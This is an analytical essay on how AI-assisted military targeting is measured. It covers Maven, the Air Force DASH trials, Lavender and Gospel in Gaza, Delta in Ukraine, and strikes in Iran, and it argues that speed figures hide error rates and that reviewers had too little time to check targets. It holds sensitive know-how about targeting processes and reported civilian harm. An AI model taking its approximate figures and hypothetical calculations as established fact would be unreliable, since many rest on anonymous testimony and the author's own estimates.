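Specialists' later estimates of the effect on supplies differed. Major General George Keegan, who had been the Seventh Air Force's intelligence chief, thought air power could impede perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the enemy's logistics. Thomas Thayer, who had run an office that analysed the war for the Pentagon, suggested that of every 100 tons North Vietnam imported, only five started down the trail, and more than two thirds of that arrived. Colonel Herman Gilster, an Air Force analyst, was more favourable, arguing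 that deliveries fell sharply in the last two dry seasons and that North Vietnam may have invaded when it did because its stocks in the South were running down.

It is hard to judge the campaign's outcome from events, since Gilster treats the invasion as possible evidence of success and Congress took it as evidence of failure. Nalty concludes that the campaign affected the timing of North Vietnam's operations but did not weaken its resolve. The Air Force could state the costs much more exactly than the effects, at slightly over $2 billion to set up and about $200 million a year to run.

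Even a perfect count of trucks would not have shown whether the attacks were working. North Vietnam's allies supplied the trucks, and the drivers, who were the most valuable part of the supply operation because they knew the road, often survived by abandoning their trucks under attack. North Vietnamese commanders could also wait to fight until they had enough supplies.

The sensors still had some value. They had helped defend the American base at Khe Sanh in 1968, where the Marines knew which approaches to watch. Afterwards, Air Force analysts still thought such sensors could work well in open country like the Sinai desert.

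### From a yellow box to a strike request

Users of the Maven Smart System have an advantage over the staff at Nakhon Phanom because they can usually see a picture of the target. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the software using public demonstrations, interviews and the supplier's documents. In 2024, the version at US Central Command combined data from 179 sources, including satellites, drones and radar, on one map.

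At the warehouse outside the port, a computer-vision model might find the trucks in a satellite or drone feed and draw a yellow box around each. The analyst would open a box, look at the image and confirm or correct the label. The user would then select the target, and the software would rank the aircraft or launchers that could hit it by time, distance and fuel. After the strike, the user would watch the results through the same system.

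CSIS writes that the user can order the strike from this screen. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes a request that goes up the chain of command for approval. The software gives people different functions according to their role, so the two accounts may describe what different users see, such as a junior analyst and a senior commander.

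Language models also let users question the data in ordinary English. According to CSIS, they can search uploaded documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action.

A 2020 test at an army base in North Carolina shows the basic sequence. A program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target, soldiers agreed, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

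Much of the gain comes from ending clerical work. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said staff used to move detections by hand among the systems that Maven has replaced. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that analysts had spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Copying coordinates between screens is slow and prone to error, so a single system could plausibly make targeting faster and more accurate.

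Nearly all the published evidence is about speed. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but does not measure either.

In test results that became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, while analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps managed 84 per cent. These figures do not include a rate of false alarms, which could matter more at a port full of ordinary trucks. Maven also did worse outside deserts, which dominated its training images. Newer models are probably much better, but the number of targets they help to process does not measure their accuracy.

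CSIS cites no independent audit of Maven's accuracy. It cites an April 2025 Government Accountability Office report on the Pentagon's wider effort to connect its sensors and commands, an effort to which Maven is now central. The auditors found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide this effort, was not tracking progress towards concrete goals, and had limited awareness of what its experiments had taught. These findings concern management and don't show whether Maven's labels are right. The Pentagon may well hold classified test results that would show this.

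### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known figure for Maven's productivity comes from Probasco. The 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which soldiers find, approve and attack practice targets, sometimes with live ammunition. Using Maven, the corps showed that a cell of about 20 people could match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many regard the 2003 cell, which had more than 2,000 staff, as the most efficient in American history.

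Probasco does not define "performance" in this comparison. It could mean targets per hour, the time from detection to firing, or the share of targets that were correct. Speed seems most likely, because she reports that the corps' commander judged the developers by targeting efficiency. She designed her study to explain how the Army and its contractors built the software, not to test the results, and relied mainly on interviews and a visit to one exercise.

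The staff numbers may not be comparable either. The figure for the corps counts people in the targeting cell, while the 2003 figure seems to include people who supported the cell from outside. Maven also has outside support: at least 21 companies worked on it, a government agency produced its vision models, and people labeled the training images. Much of this work serves many units, so dividing it fairly among them would be difficult, but leaving it all out makes the reduction in staff look larger than it was.

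Such figures also change as people repeat them. Kahn and colleagues' West Point paper cites Probasco for the claim that Maven cut the time needed to target accurately "by a factor of 100". The staff numbers, 2,000 and 20, also differ by a factor of 100, so a ratio of staff may have been repeated as a ratio of times.

The 2003 cell also worked in a war, with real civilians and an enemy that was trying to hide. An exercise is easier in those respects, but it allows much better measurement because the organisers know where they put the targets. They could count how many the exercise cell found, how many it missed and how often it chose the wrong object. If those three numbers were published, outsiders would learn more from them than from the comparison with 2003.

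Exercises can also expose faults that users in a war might never notice. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon series noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. The developers released new versions every 90 days and tested them in regular exercises. Soldiers who complained about DCGS-A, the Army's older intelligence system, would probably have welcomed the same arrangement.

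Army leaders hope to go further and make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. If a cell of 20 had to do this alone, it would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. That may be plenty for dismissing an empty field, but it is very little for deciding on a building whose file is ten years old.

### Plans in eight seconds

The US Air Force has published more about how it measures human-machine teams than the Army has about Maven. In 2025 it held three two-week experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software developers watched air battle managers, the people who direct aircraft in combat, and then wrote tools to help them. The main accounts are three official releases: *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*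 (Henley, 2025), *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (U.S. Department of War, 2025) and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026).

| | DASH-1, April | DASH-2, July | DASH-3, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Match weapons to targets | Plan a full course of action |
| Developers | Four companies and a military team | Six companies and a military team | Six companies and a military team |
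| People alone | The baseline for the ratios below | 3 plans in 16 minutes | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans valid |
| Tools, or people with tools | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under a minute, 97% valid for the best tool |
| Errors | "On par" with people | Accuracy "on par" with people | The validity rates above |

The DASH-2 times come from Major General Robert Claude, whose account was less positive than the official release. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said that some of the AI's plans were unworkable and that the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said a tool might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. He thought developers could fix such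 faults if they had more than two weeks.

Claude's account is compatible with the official claim of equal accuracy. If people and software both get 70 per cent of their plans right, three human plans contain about one bad one and ten machine plans contain three. The error rate is the same, but whoever checks the machine's plans has about three times as many errors to find, and the plans arrive within seconds.

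At full output, two of the developers' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. At 30 seconds apiece, an officer would need two and a half hours to check the solutions to one problem. In practice, officers would look only at the first few, so the validity of those matters far more than the total number, but the release does not give a validity rate for them.

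DASH-3 produced the most striking comparison, with AI tools scoring 97 per cent and human planners 48. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, explained the low human score in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately set participants problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. Participants had an hour and about 20 pages of new documents, and they worked with unfamiliar unclassified data instead of their usual systems. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

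That baseline is reasonable for testing who copes better with an unfamiliar problem under time pressure, which happens in war, but it is a poor measure of how the tools compare with an experienced crew doing its usual job.

The 97 per cent is also the best tool's score, while the 48 per cent describes human plans in general. Selecting the best tool after scoring tends to overstate its validity. If seven tools all had a true validity of 85 per cent, and assessors scored 30 plans from each, the top score would average about 93 per cent by chance. Chance on that scale cannot explain a gap of 49 points, but the average score of all seven tools would have been a fairer comparison with the human figure.

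The winning tool also had a lot of human help. Before timing began, its developers had put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance. The one-minute planning time excludes this work, just as the figure of 20 people at the 18th Airborne Corps excludes the contractors. Producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to reach an executable plan. If the other 12 took an hour in total, cutting this step from 19 minutes to one would shorten the whole process by 23 per cent.

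The DASH-3 simulation could not fully represent weather, the source of Claude's example in DASH-2, so organisers announced effects such as closed airfields themselves. A plan that sent an infrared weapon into cloud might therefore have been judged valid. The official account does not specify who judged validity, what criteria they used, or whether they knew which plans came from a machine.

Although the DASH experiments were about human-machine teaming, the DASH-3 figures compare machines only with unaided people. DASH-1 did report how teams performed. Its battle managers worked first without the tools and then with them in similar scenarios, so some of the sevenfold gain in speed could have come from practice. The Air Force could have ruled this out by having half the crews use the tools first.

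One participant in DASH-3, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, and said they had increased her trust. She may have been right, but Endsley warns against starting from the machine's plan, and nobody has published how many of the bad plans the officers noticed. That number would be a better measure of human-machine teaming than any of the speeds.

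Ohlund acknowledged that none of the tools was ready for operational use. The Air Force ran a larger experiment, MASH, in May 2026. In July, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) quoted him as saying that the data analysis was "ongoing" but that early trends showed much faster decisions. Results on speed are available first because a clock records it, while someone has to read the plans to find out whether they would work.

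### What a good measure would need

Officials still use output as proof of success. Harper reports that Stanley cited 13,000 targets struck in 38 days of the war with Iran and called it "using AI at scale". The number is probably much more reliable than the count of trucks in Laos, since satellites can photograph a building the next morning. It shows that the forces hit 13,000 places, but not how many of them were what the target files described.

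Investigators could check the target descriptions by reviewing a random sample of 300 of the 13,000 targets. If every description in the sample was correct, they could be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below 1 per cent. Ten people could do the work in three weeks if each target took four hours. The sample would have to be random because one picked by the command could understate the error rate, and the reviewers would need evidence from outside the original file.

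A second sample would have to come from objects that the software did not flag or that analysts dismissed. Otherwise the measure would have the same flaw as the Air Force's knowledge of traffic in Laos, which covered a good deal about the roads it watched but very little about other roads.

A fair exercise compares similar crews doing a familiar task with and without the tool, scored by judges who do not know which crews used it. The measured time should include preparing the data and checking the answers. Organisers could also add wrong labels or unworkable plans to the queue and count how many the crew catches, which would directly measure how well the crew supervises the tool. The opposing team should be free to adapt, since a tool that does well against passive targets may do badly against an opponent who tries to deceive it, for example by playing recordings of trucks to its sensors.

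Outcomes are harder to measure, because nobody can rerun a war without the software. Commanders can at least write down beforehand what the enemy should no longer be able to do if the campaign is working, and by when. In Laos, that would have meant stating in 1968 how large an attack North Vietnam should be unable to supply by 1972.

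## Accounts of AI targeting systems in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

In three recent wars, armed forces have used AI to find targets faster than their staffs could have by hand. None has published a random check of whether the targets matched their files. Most of the public record is testimony from anonymous soldiers and statements by officials defending their own side. It is a poor guide to error rates, but it gives some idea of what reviewers could see and how long they had to look.

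### Lavender and Gospel

In 2021 Yossi Sariel, the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, published *The Human-Machine Team* under a pen name. He proposed a machine that would produce thousands of targets during a war. Despite the book's title, he treated people in this proposal mainly as a source of delay, since the machine was meant to remove the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.

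The Israeli military used two AI targeting systems in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Gospel recommends places to strike, such as tunnels, rocket launchers and the family homes of suspected militants. Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. According to The Washington Post, which investigated both systems in late 2024, a person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas files.

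Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses *positive-unlabelled learning*. In this method, developers give the model data on people they already believe to be militants and on a much larger, unlabelled population. The model finds features that are more common in the first group and scores everyone else by how closely they resemble that group. But a feature that is common among militants can also have an innocent cause. Civilians who flee bombing change address and lose phones, so the war could have raised their scores.

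The first detailed account came from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. In the first weeks of the war, the army did not require officers to examine why the system had chosen someone. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, only to check that the target was male. The officers knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

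Ynet reported that this error rate came from a random sample that the intelligence unit checked before the military approved wide use of the system. It probably means that one in ten of the people marked was not a militant. The other reading, that Lavender judged 90 per cent of all people correctly, doesn't fit the total number marked. If Gaza had a million adults, 30,000 of them militants, a system with that accuracy would have marked about 124,000 people.

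On the first reading, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked were not militants. Checking that a target is male removes only the women among them. If one in ten of those 3,700 were women, the check would catch 370 errors and leave 3,330.

### The military's reply

The IDF, Israel's armed forces, replied in 2024 that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said analysts had to verify each target independently and denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

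The denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation that Human Rights Watch describes. In it, Unit 8200's head of AI and data science explained a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and said the unit had first used it in Gaza in 2021.

The military's statement about verification could well describe its directives accurately, but Kingsley (2024) reported in The New York Times article *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* that practice varied. In some units, officers confirmed someone as a militant only if they overheard the person talking about their role in Hamas's military wing. In others, according to three officers, a listing in Lavender was enough. The military responded that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

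The dispute resumed in September 2026 with the release of *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) quotes the military as saying that AI had "never independently selected targets to strike". According to the military, authorised intelligence officers identified targets and operational commanders decided whether to attack. This is compatible with Abraham's account, because approving a name after 20 seconds still formally counts as identifying a target.

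The military also objected that the film's witnesses had worked only on the early intelligence stages and were speculating about the rest, according to *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* (Shapiro, 2026). That is a fair objection to their testimony about final approvals, such as one witness's claim that commanders approved a strike they expected to kill around 500 civilians. The military denies ever approving a strike on anything like that scale. But the objection is weak against testimony about how units identified people, which the military itself says is the job of intelligence officers.

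The film is also less independent of the 2024 reporting than it may appear. Abraham and Szor (2026) write in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years and had already published some of the testimony as articles. Kingsley's investigation is better corroboration because it drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials and on military orders that officers verified. The Washington Post had more than a dozen sources. Anonymity makes it impossible to rule out that some people spoke to several outlets. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the systems.

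### What commanders allowed

The later investigations focused more on orders than on software. Kingsley reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October, Israel's high command authorized mid-ranking officers to strike the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk up to five civilian deaths, but rarely ten or more. A senior officer said the leadership changed the rules because it believed Israel faced an existential threat. From November, the military halved the limit on civilian deaths for strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat.

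The military says its directives never gave "automatic authorization" to endanger a fixed number of civilians. This need not contradict Kingsley, because 20 may have been an upper limit within which officers still had to use their judgment.

The limit on bystanders per strike can matter far more than the accuracy of the software. Suppose officers order 100 strikes on suspected junior militants, ten of whom are civilians. With a limit of 20 bystanders per strike, the orders could endanger up to 2,010 civilians, including the ten misidentified. Perfect identification would cancel ten strikes and lower the maximum to 1,800. Keeping the faulty identification but returning to a limit of five would lower it to 510. These are upper limits, not estimates of deaths, but they show why a better model alone would have been a weak remedy.

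Commanders also controlled the score above which Lavender marked someone as a target. In a hypothetical example, a strict threshold marks 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 are civilians, an error rate of 10 per cent. Commanders then lower the threshold to get more targets, which adds 27,000 people with weaker evidence against them. If a quarter of these are civilians, the list now contains 7,750 errors, or 21 per cent. A unit that still quoted the 10 per cent from its original sample would be giving about half the true rate, even though nobody had changed the software. No public account reports what threshold the military was using when it took its sample, or whether it sampled again later.

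At the start of the war, the military also reduced the number of pieces of human-derived intelligence that analysts needed to validate a Lavender prediction from two to one, according to The Washington Post. Vetting a recommendation could take anywhere from three minutes to five hours. One person familiar with the process thought halving the work was acceptable in a war, but said "the problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work."

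Officers also needed to estimate how many civilians were in a building. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what share of residents remained in each. Officers then typically assumed that every building in a sector had emptied at the same rate. If a block of flats had 40 residents before the war and a quarter of the sector's people remained, the estimate would be ten, even if three families had taken shelter with relatives there and the real number was 30. In one unit, software showed a green light for any building it estimated to be at 25 per cent occupancy or less, which meant the building could go to a commander for a decision.

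Commanders often couldn't tell how much of the intelligence they received came from a machine. An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders did not distinguish algorithmic findings from human ones. A former senior official doubted that even the people who prepared the reports always knew the difference.

The prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, pressed for more targets. About two days into the war, he asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that it did not have 5,000 approved targets. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, takes this exchange from an Israeli newspaper. His essay openly argues against the war, but the exchange fits what officers told Kingsley, that the air force used up much of its vetted list within days and that many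 officers were then encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day.

By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, or nearly 430 a day. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that Gospel produced 100 a day. At that rate, Gospel would have produced only 3,500 targets in 35 days. Either it had become much faster, or a large share of the 15,000 targets came from older lists and from officers using other tools.

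### Bias and orders

Writers often cite Lavender as an example of automation bias, and a little of the testimony supports this. A soldier quoted in the London Review of Books had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" and said the machine "did it coldly". But the soldier also said, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, that everyone there had lost people on 7 October. Grieving soldiers may choose targets worse than a machine would, in which case preferring the machine is not a bias.

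In another quotation in the same article, the source claimed to have had "zero added-value as a human" and to have done little more than approve the machine's choices. This is evidence against bias, because the reviewer did not overestimate Lavender. They understood that their review added nothing and carried it out as the procedure allowed.

Commanders can leave a reviewer with little to review by accepting a known error rate in advance, dropping the requirement to look at the raw intelligence, or setting a daily quota that only quick approvals can meet. Training reviewers to be more sceptical of machines would probably achieve little under these conditions, because even a sceptic who has 20 seconds and isn't required to open the file has no evidence for rejecting a target.

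The differences between units are the best evidence that orders mattered more than a psychological tendency to defer to the software. If deference had been enough to make people stop checking, officers in every unit would have tended to stop, but officers in some units kept listening for proof in a suspect's own words. The comparison is imperfect because those units may have had different targets, more time or better Arabic speakers, though commanders also allocate each of these.

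The 20-second review seems to reflect a decision about the pace of the war more than a shortage of staff. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the target centre early in the war. If all 300 had spent eight hours a day on nothing but the 37,000 names, they could have given each name half an hour and finished in about eight days. They had other duties, so it would have taken longer.

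Legal and technical researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak are more critical of the software. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), they discuss an analysis that finds Lavender violates international humanitarian law. The two explanations can both be true. A score based on phone habits and social contacts may be unfit for identifying combatants at any threshold, and commanders may also have chosen a threshold that made the problem worse.

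### Delta in Ukraine

Ukraine's best-known system, Delta, is a cloud-based map on which units share what they know about Russian forces, mostly the locations of vehicles, guns and positions near the front. The volunteer group Aerorozvidka started it, and the defence ministry later took it over. Delta combines drone video, satellite images, sensor data and soldiers' reports. Civilians can also report Russian movements through a government chatbot, which makes them log in with an official digital identity to discourage false reports.

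Analysts compare these reports and look for confirmation before treating a position as reliable. Two villagers who report a tank behind a barn may be passing on the same sighting. A drone flown over the barn ten minutes later provides a separate observation and can show whether the tank has moved.

Speed can improve accuracy because many of the targets move. Developers of GIS Arta, a Ukrainian program that assigns targets to artillery, have said it cut the time from detection to firing from about 20 minutes to about one. A tank driving at 15 kilometres an hour covers 5 kilometres in 20 minutes but only 250 metres in one. For a fixed target such as a school, firing sooner does not make the description in the file more accurate.

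Delta's users also have to worry about outsiders gaining access to it. In December 2022, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported that attackers had used a hijacked defence ministry email account to send Delta's users malware disguised as a security update. Soldiers might reasonably hesitate to put their own positions on a shared map, even if it shows the enemy's accurately. A low rate of use could therefore reflect distrust of the software's security or of its findings.

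Most English-language accounts of Ukraine's AI targeting systems come from Ukrainian officials, developers and sympathetic analysts, who have good reason to stress success while the country seeks foreign support. Officials credit computer vision with spotting thousands of pieces of Russian equipment a week, but software can count the same vehicle many times, as American pilots did with trucks in Laos. Some people in the industry are openly wary, including a Ukrainian drone developer who said in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) that the Minab strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

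### Maven and Claude in Iran

The United States went to war with Iran in February 2026 with a language model already built into its targeting software. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude became part of the Maven Smart System in late 2024. Commanders could ask the system to list one kind of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank the results by importance. After a strike, the system could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Klare adds that the US military has since barred Anthropic for refusing to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited OpenAI and others to replace it.

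American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. O'Connor puts the total at 13,000 after one month, but the White House figure that Klare cites covers only American strikes over 38 days.

Hitting 1,000 targets on the first day meant an average of one every 86 seconds, but that figure doesn't measure review time, since planners could prepare fixed targets long before the war. The later pace may be a better measure of the reviewers' workload. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) puts the total after four days at nearly 2,000, so the forces hit about 330 targets a day after the first day, and they kept up roughly that rate until day 38. If the intelligence agencies had vetted every target at the recommended 20 candidates per session, they would have needed 16 or 17 sessions a day.

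American officials have described the system as an aid to human decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in March that AI tools filtered large amounts of information almost at once, which helped leaders to "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". He said this less than two weeks after his forces had hit the school, and he had an obvious interest in presenting the process as sound. His statement is probably true, but he said only who made the decisions, not what evidence they looked at.

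Former officials doubt that operators could keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that operators' time to review the intelligence was "exceedingly small" and that one design flaw can cause outsized problems because software now does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a similar warning from critics at a Washington hearing in September. Feldstein, who now works at a research institute, does not claim to have watched the reviews, so his view is informed judgment rather than testimony. No one has given an account of approving targets in Iran comparable to those of the Israeli officers.

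A second agency's opinion may also have been less independent than it looked. When a Defense Intelligence Agency record is out of date, officers are supposed to consult the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, but Völkerrechtsblog notes that this agency itself uses Maven to highlight areas of interest. Its analysts would still provide an independent check if they opened recent images of every site, but both agencies could miss the same omission if the analysts looked mainly where Maven directed them.

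By July, Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites. Israel had reached a similar point in Gaza within days, and its officers came under pressure to find more targets. It is unknown whether Central Command lowered any standard in response.

### Agents that propose targets

Software agents could shorten the process further. A language model of the kind used in Iran answers a commander's question, while an agent also selects which databases to search, runs the searches and passes each result to the next step. The tool Tucker described in June 2026 is meant to give American commanders new target options within seconds.

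Checking an agent's proposal means checking the steps that led to it. Suppose an agent finds an object, identifies it as a missile launcher, estimates the number of civilians nearby, chooses a weapon and selects an aircraft, and gets each step right 98 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, all five steps will be right about 90 per cent of the time. The commander may see only the last step, and the choice of aircraft can be sensible even if the object is not a missile launcher. Concerns about governing such tools therefore include who can inspect the intermediate steps and who may change what the agent is allowed to search or do.

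Two American regional commands already use AI agents to help with planning, through a Pentagon programme called Thunderforge. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of material that Breaking Defense published, independent testers found that planning teams using agents completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, with output at least as good. This finding deserves caution because the material promotes an eBook by Scale AI, which sells such agents, and the summary does not name the testers or explain how they judged quality. But a comparison that uses control groups and scores quality is a better kind of test than most of those behind Maven's speed figures. The reported gain is also much smaller than the tenfold improvements officials have claimed.

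### What the reviewers knew

A human review adds something only if the reviewer knows, or can find out, something the machine does not.

| War | What a reviewer could learn that the machine did not know | Time to learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza, late 2023 | What a suspect said on the phone, and who was in the building | Over an hour to trace a building's other residents; some reviewers took 20 seconds in all |
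| Ukraine | What a new drone flight showed | Often minutes, before the target moved |
| Iran, 2026 | Whether recent images or public sources contradicted the file | Months or more for sites chosen before the war; unknown for lists made during it |

Soldiers who reviewed targets in Gaza and understood Arabic could listen to a call and recognise a joke, a code word or a worried parent, which the military's language software was liable to miss. An internal audit had found that some of this software failed to understand key slang. Officers sometimes hacked a target's phone to hear who else was in the room, but they seldom had time to do this for junior militants, who made up most of the target list.

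Drones and shells are scarce in Ukraine, and a crew that wastes one may need it later the same day, so crews have an incentive to check their targets. Israeli officers lacked that incentive in the first weeks of the war in Gaza. Kingsley reports that Israel began to conserve ammunition in November 2023, around the time it tightened some of its rules, though international outcry was another reason for the tighter rules.

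The Iran case is the most frustrating of the three, because reviewers had time before the war to check fixed sites, and a web search could sometimes have given them the information they lacked. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He thought checking the result afterwards mattered more than whether a human or a machine made the decision.

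There is little evidence from any of the three wars on how often targeting mistakes happen. Eleven Israeli officers involved in selecting targets told Kingsley that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even in its own reviews, so they could hardly tell whether their estimates were accurate. The military says that it does assess the aftermath of strikes and that this has led to reviews of hundreds of incidents. Even 900 reviews would equal only 6 per cent of the targets struck in the first 35 days, and reviews prompted by suspected mistakes cannot show how often mistakes happen.

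## Trials of remedies: displays, training and procedures

Inquiries into accidents and wrong strikes usually end with recommendations, but armed forces seldom test whether these work. The best-known exception is Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research programme the US Navy started after the Vincennes shootdown. Its researchers designed a new display for warship commanders, tested it with experienced crews, and later combined it with training.

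### The display that followed Vincennes

The researchers began by watching officers use the Navy's existing equipment in simulated crowded coastal waters. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and held on to their first judgment of a contact whatever they learned later. The Vincennes crew had also reported a descent that never happened. Since officers made the same error in a simulator, with no lives at risk, it seems fairly ordinary.

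Most of the errors in these tests, however, were omissions. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, report that officers often failed to defend the ship or take steps the rules of engagement required. They had too many contacts to keep in mind.

The display served the captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the fighting on the captain's behalf. Its designers chose not to filter the data or automate the decision. One panel plotted a contact's height and range over time, so an officer could see a climb without remembering earlier readings. Another listed the required actions and the earliest and latest times each would be useful. A third listed the evidence for and against the contact being a threat, and the assumptions behind either conclusion. For example, calling an aircraft a threat might require assuming that it was carrying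 a weapon, which the officer could check by sending a friendly aircraft to look.

Eight expert teams each worked through four scenarios, two with the display and two without, in varying order. With the display, they identified more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, but not at the end, when the dangerous ones may have been obvious without it. They were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They talked less and needed to clarify a contact's speed, altitude or IFF reply less often.

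These are good results, but they don't show that the display would have saved the airliner. Morrison and colleagues don't report how often teams fired on harmless aircraft, and a display that speeds up defence could make that mistake more likely. The teams issued as many warnings with the display as without it. The officers rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but that was only their opinion. They also looked at it less often than at the panels for quick decisions.

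### Adding training to the display

The programme's last experiment tested the display and training together. In *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision*, Johnston, Fiore and colleagues (2002) compared 16 teams of six naval officers. Eight teams used standard equipment. The other eight used the display and took a course in judging ambiguous contacts and working as a team, with practice scenarios that they replayed and criticised. The researchers could not assign the teams at random.

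A rater who did not know which teams had taken the course judged the trained teams better at exchanging information, communicating and showing initiative. They improved least at supporting one another, and that difference could have been due to chance. This weak result matters because the Navy later criticised a lack of "forceful backup" on the Gettysburg.

Johnston and colleagues also combined performance and workload in one score, which rises when a team does well or its members report less effort. Captains and tactical action officers with the display averaged 0.20, and those without it averaged −0.32. The four other members of each team scored about the same in both groups. Everyone in a team received the same performance score, so the difference between the display's users and their teammates can come only from the workload they reported. It does not show that the display helped its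 users decide better.

The averages imply that captains and tactical action officers without the display reported over half a standard deviation more workload than their teammates, while those with it reported about a third of a standard deviation less. Reducing the workload of the two busiest people on the team is valuable, but it is not the same as improving their decisions.

The groups also differed more on correct but late actions than on timely ones. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the trained teams took longer and did better without working harder. The trained teams may instead have eventually taken actions that the other teams never took. Either would be an improvement if a late action still helps, as it usually would for a suspected depot but might not for an incoming missile.

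The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the display from that of the training. The research plan in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith) describes five teams that used the display without the training, but the later analysis leaves them out. According to the plan, all the TADMUS courses together would have taken about 12.5 hours, which the researchers cut to 5.5. For a crew of six, that is 33 working hours, plus the instructors' time.

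### Displays of reliability and confidence

Armies have tried to prevent fratricide on the ground with a small version of IFF. A device on a soldier's rifle sends a query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If the device receives no reply, it reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 people use a simulated version whose reliability varied, and told half of them how reliable it was. Those who were told adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately as the reliability changed.

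The students in the hidden-soldier experiment had not adjusted in this way, perhaps because each used only one program and could not compare its accuracy with another's. An analyst who reads once, in a manual, that a detector is 90 per cent accurate is in much the same position.

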